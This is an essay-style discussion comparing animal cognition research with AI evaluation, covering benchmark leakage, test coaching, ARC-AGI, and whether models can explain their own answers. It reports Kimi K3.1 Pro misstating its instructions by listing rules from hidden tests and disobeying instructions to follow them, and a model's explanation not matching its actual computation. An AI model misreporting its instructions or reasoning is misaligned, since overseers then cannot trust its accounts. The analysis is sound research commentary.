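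*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to catch the worst cases. The researchers tested four base models, which are language models that developers have not yet fine-tuned into chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, one of them with its original misspelling, "examble", and 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

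The researchers then rescored the models, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. The new score is a minimum, though, because ERNIE might have answered some of those questions without having seen them. On GSM8K its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions still counted. Of those, it got

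17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

right, compared with about 92% of the questions it could recite. Either ERNIE could have solved most of the problems anyway, or it had also seen the others and didn't recite them.

Reworded questions are much harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model all it needs to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems, even though they searched only 1% of the data from the main stage of training, along with all the data from later stages. No standard filter removed more than about 6.5% of these duplicates.

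Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but hardly changed on a related test. Accuracy still rose by 10 or 11 points when duplicates made up four in 10,000 training items, the rate they had estimated for real training data.

Olmo 3 improved on new questions from a familiar test but showed no improvement on a related test. An ape would show the same pattern if practice with some trap tubes made it better at all trap tubes but no better at trap tables. It would have learned more than a list of answers, but not what tubes and tables have in common. So success on new questions from a familiar test is weaker evidence of causal understanding than it seems. The evidence that the improvement didn't extend to the related test is less secure, because Olmo 3 was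 close to guessing on that test and perhaps couldn't have shown any progress.

### Training towards a test

Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers could get around the private puzzles that the Foundation uses for official ARC scores. They could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that most private puzzles would resemble one the model had already practised.

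The Foundation believes that something like this has happened. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does, although the prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation acknowledges that it can't tell whether developers trained on such puzzles deliberately, or how much the training helped.

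Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, compare this to coaching in human testing. Animal research has no close equivalent. Povinelli's chimpanzees took part in experiments for years and must have learned a good deal about being tested, but nobody had a commercial reason to raise their scores.

A company can also inflate a score by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. Suppose it trains 20 equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will on average be about 3.7 points above the versions' true level.

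Training a model for a test makes some of its failures more informative. A chimpanzee may fail a changed task because everything about the task is unfamiliar, but that explanation is less likely for a model that has trained intensively on similar tasks. MaxxBench makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 84% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68% of its attempts at the changed ones. Part of its success on the original tasks probably came from familiarity, unless the changes also made the tasks harder, which a trial with human programmers could show.

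### Making a test new

For its next test, ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired people to design small games unlike existing ones. Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid, and the player has to work out the goal without instructions. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game takes 1,000 lines to solve separately, the two are too similar if a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both.

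Povinelli and Henley complained that nobody has a principled measure of how new a task is. Program length is a promising start because it depends on what the games require, not how they look. However, someone has to find the short programs, and the method compares the games only with each other, not with everything a model has read. The designers also expect every player to understand ideas such as solid objects, gravity and bouncing, so the games may combine these ideas in new ways but don't test whether a model can discover gravity.

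In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on these games, all of which people could solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra later scored 99.9% on private games and used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. It can't have memorized the solutions unless the games had leaked, but developers could have used the public games for practice. ARC Prize credits Astra with working out causal models of the games, but points out that the games follow fixed rules and are far simpler than the real world.

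### What a new proof shows

The objection that language models only repeat what they have read is wrong as a general claim, because a model has solved a problem that nobody had solved before. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve other open problems. Sol must have drawn on known techniques, as human mathematicians do, but it can't have copied the proof.

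The proof is not evidence of a model of the physical world, though. The conjecture is about whether a set of loops can cover every line in a network exactly twice, and proving it requires no concept of weight or support. Sol was much less impressive on Zhang and colleagues' videos with altered physics.

We can safely assume that a person who proves a difficult theorem also knows what happens to a cup pushed off a table, because people learn that years before they can prove theorems. A network may not acquire abilities in the same order, so its success at a task people find hard doesn't guarantee that it can do one they find easy.

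### Shared ancestry

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago, and their brains are still similar in many ways. If both solve a problem the same way, they may well have inherited the same mechanism, which is a reason to think the chimpanzee is using whatever the human is using.

Ancestry affects how confident a test result should make us. Suppose an animal that understands support is four times as likely to pass a certain test as one that doesn't. If we put the chance of understanding at 50% because of the animal's ancestry, a pass would raise it to 80%. If we started at 10%, a pass would raise it to only about 31%.

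The argument from ancestry is weaker, however, for the abilities in dispute. If Povinelli is right that humans reason about unobservable causes in addition to using older abilities they share with apes, humans and apes may behave alike because both are using the older abilities. The argument is also weak for crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago.

Networks share no ancestor with us. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that arguments from evolutionary history, which are central to debates about animal consciousness, don't straightforwardly apply to language models. The same is true of evolutionary arguments about causal understanding.

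The lack of shared ancestry also makes it harder to justify giving networks tests that psychologists designed for people. Millière and Buckner discuss the false-belief test, in which someone predicts where a person will look for an object that was moved without that person's knowledge. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children. But language models did much worse when Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories, even though the new versions still required reasoning about a false belief. Psychologists have other evidence that children understand beliefs, including how early the ability appears, whereas the case for GPT-3 rested on the test. And because language models learn from human text, we should expect them to resemble people in many ways, whatever mechanism they use.

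Buckner and others suggest comparing architecture and learning instead. Millière and Buckner argue that networks would be better models of human thought if they had something like our separate systems for memory, attention and planning, and if they learned from the sort of experience a child has. Aw and colleagues' network partly meets the second condition, since it learned from video recorded by children's head cameras.

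Similarities like these suggest hypotheses, but they are weaker evidence than close common descent. Nobody knows which similarities matter. A network's architecture limits what it can learn, but networks with almost the same architecture can still learn different things. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned to represent forces when they could use two past positions, but ellipses when they could use a hundred.

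People specify exactly what a network's training rewards, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, whereas biologists have to infer what natural selection favoured in an ape's ancestors. Researchers can therefore predict a network's mistakes from its training more precisely than biologists can predict an ape's from its ancestry. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues used what training rewards to predict that language models would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

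We can still infer some similarities between networks from their descent. Developers often make several models by fine-tuning the same base model, so if the base model has memorised a test, the fine-tuned models probably have too.

### A million trials of one network

Studies of causal understanding in animals usually have few subjects. Visalberghi and Limongelli tested four capuchins, only one of which solved the tube, and much of what we know about how rooks deal with traps comes from groups of seven or eight birds. Researchers seldom know everything an animal has experienced, and they can test its first response to a task only once.

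Researchers can copy a network, restore it to its earlier state after every trial, and test it a million times. Vafa and colleagues, for example, started each round of fine-tuning from the same weights. Researchers can't reset an ape, so one that uses a stick and later its fingers may have learned something in between.

A million trials of one network are still trials of a single subject, however. Training that starts from different random weights may produce a network that solves the task in a different way. If researchers train *n* networks and give each one *m* trials, the standard error of the average score is

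√(*b*²/*n* + *w*²/(*nm*)),

where *b* is the standard deviation between networks and *w* is the standard deviation between trials of the same network. Suppose *b* is 10 percentage points and *w* is 50. With 10,000 trials of one network, the standard error is about 10 points. With 1,000 trials of each of ten networks, it is about 3.2 points, although the total number of trials is the same.

How many networks a study needs depends on its claim. One successful rook, or one Othello-GPT, is enough to show that something is possible. But the claim that transformers trained on orbits generally don't learn Newton's laws requires several training runs, preferably using different training methods. Few people could afford to train a leading language model even twice, so most findings about such models come from a single training run.

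Other researchers also need to be able to repeat the experiment. Early comparative psychologists relied heavily on anecdotes, which led them to overestimate animals, and their successors learned to insist on repeatable conditions. Millière and Buckner worry that research on language models is repeating this mistake. Companies keep the data and training methods of their best models secret, so some of the most striking results are essentially anecdotes about systems that outsiders can't examine. Researchers can study open models such as Olmo 3 instead, but their findings may not hold for larger models.

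### What counts as the individual?

It is much harder to say what belongs to an AI system than what belongs to a chimpanzee. ARC Prize tested Astra with two versions of the software that connects it to the games. In one version, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier steps, and the software condensed long histories. That version produced the 99.9% score. NVIDIA (2026) reports an even larger difference for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose score rose from 30% to 100% when it became part of a bigger system.

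Some systems contain several agents. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one built for an earlier version of ARC. Its agents work separately to write and test programs, and another component inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the high scores of this system and a related one to many design choices rather than any single part.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) discuss a similar problem with robot swarms, which may have abilities that no single robot has. They recommend methods that work at any scale, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether the robot or the swarm is the proper subject. Biologists sometimes treat a colony of ants or bees as a single "superorganism" for a similar reason.

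A claim about what a system can do should specify the weights, prompt, settings and surrounding software, because changing any of these can change the result, while a claim about what a network has learned should concern only the weights. This matters for world models because a system can keep one outside the network. Astra recorded the state and rules of each game in its own compact notation. When it could also run code, it wrote programs that modelled a game and compared their predictions with what happened. Those programs contain a model of the game even if Astra's weights do not.

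The closest thing to a species may be all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starts, with each trained network as an individual. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 would then be different species, and a finding about one might not hold for the other. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin sensibly want researchers to tie each description of a model's behaviour to a particular version. Using a different prompt is like putting the same animal in a different situation, so a researcher who gives one network ten prompts has still tested only one subject.

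### Fear, distraction and settings

Animals may fail tests for many reasons unrelated to understanding, such as being frightened, distracted or not hungry enough to care about the food. A network can similarly fail because of the test's instructions or format. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. The scores tripled after it changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Much of Sol's apparent inability to learn the games came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

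Models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act and looks a little like motivation. When Astra could keep only its notes, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. But it scored 35.2% with the setting at "none", about twice its score at low effort, so the comparison with motivation is limited.

Such problems are easier to investigate in networks than in animals. Wong suspected that loud tones had startled the rats in one experiment, and had to test more rats to find out. An AI researcher can try a hundred formats on identical copies of a network. But if the researcher reports only the best result, luck will inflate it, just as it inflates the score of the best of 20 versions. It is safer to choose the format on one set of tasks and report the results on another.

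### Can a model explain its own answers?

Unlike an ape pulling a string, a language model can give reasons for what it does. But when a model talks about unobservable causes such as gravity, this is much weaker evidence of understanding than when a person does, because we would expect any system trained on human text to talk that way. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about models that claim to be conscious. They also note that the chatbots of 2024 readily took back what they had said when someone suggested they were wrong.

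It is still useful to check whether a model's explanation of a particular answer matches how it got that answer, because sometimes it doesn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, but the explanation it gave Anthropic researchers was the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

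In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro tasks from Terminal-Bench, which grades models' work with hidden tests, and asked it to list the instructions it had received. When the task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, it listed exact ranges for all four voices, which were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. In its lists for 34 of 66 tasks, an automatic judge found rules that appeared to come from the hidden tests, compared with 6 for the previous version of Kimi.

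These lists were wrong about what the instructions contained, but they seem to have revealed rules the model was following. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rule. Similarly, the capuchin Rb kept avoiding the trap after the experimenters turned it upside down. But Rb lost nothing by doing so, whereas the model was disobeying its instructions, which makes its behaviour better evidence of a learned rule.

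Notes that a model writes for its own use may be more reliable than explanations it gives afterwards, because its later steps can depend on the notes. But the notes may leave a lot out. Astra did far better when it kept its hidden reasoning as well as its notes, though some of the improvement may have come from condensing the history. Researchers could test whether Astra relies on a particular note by changing it, for example to give the wrong position for an object. If Astra's next moves stayed the same, it probably wasn't using that note, even if the original was accurate.
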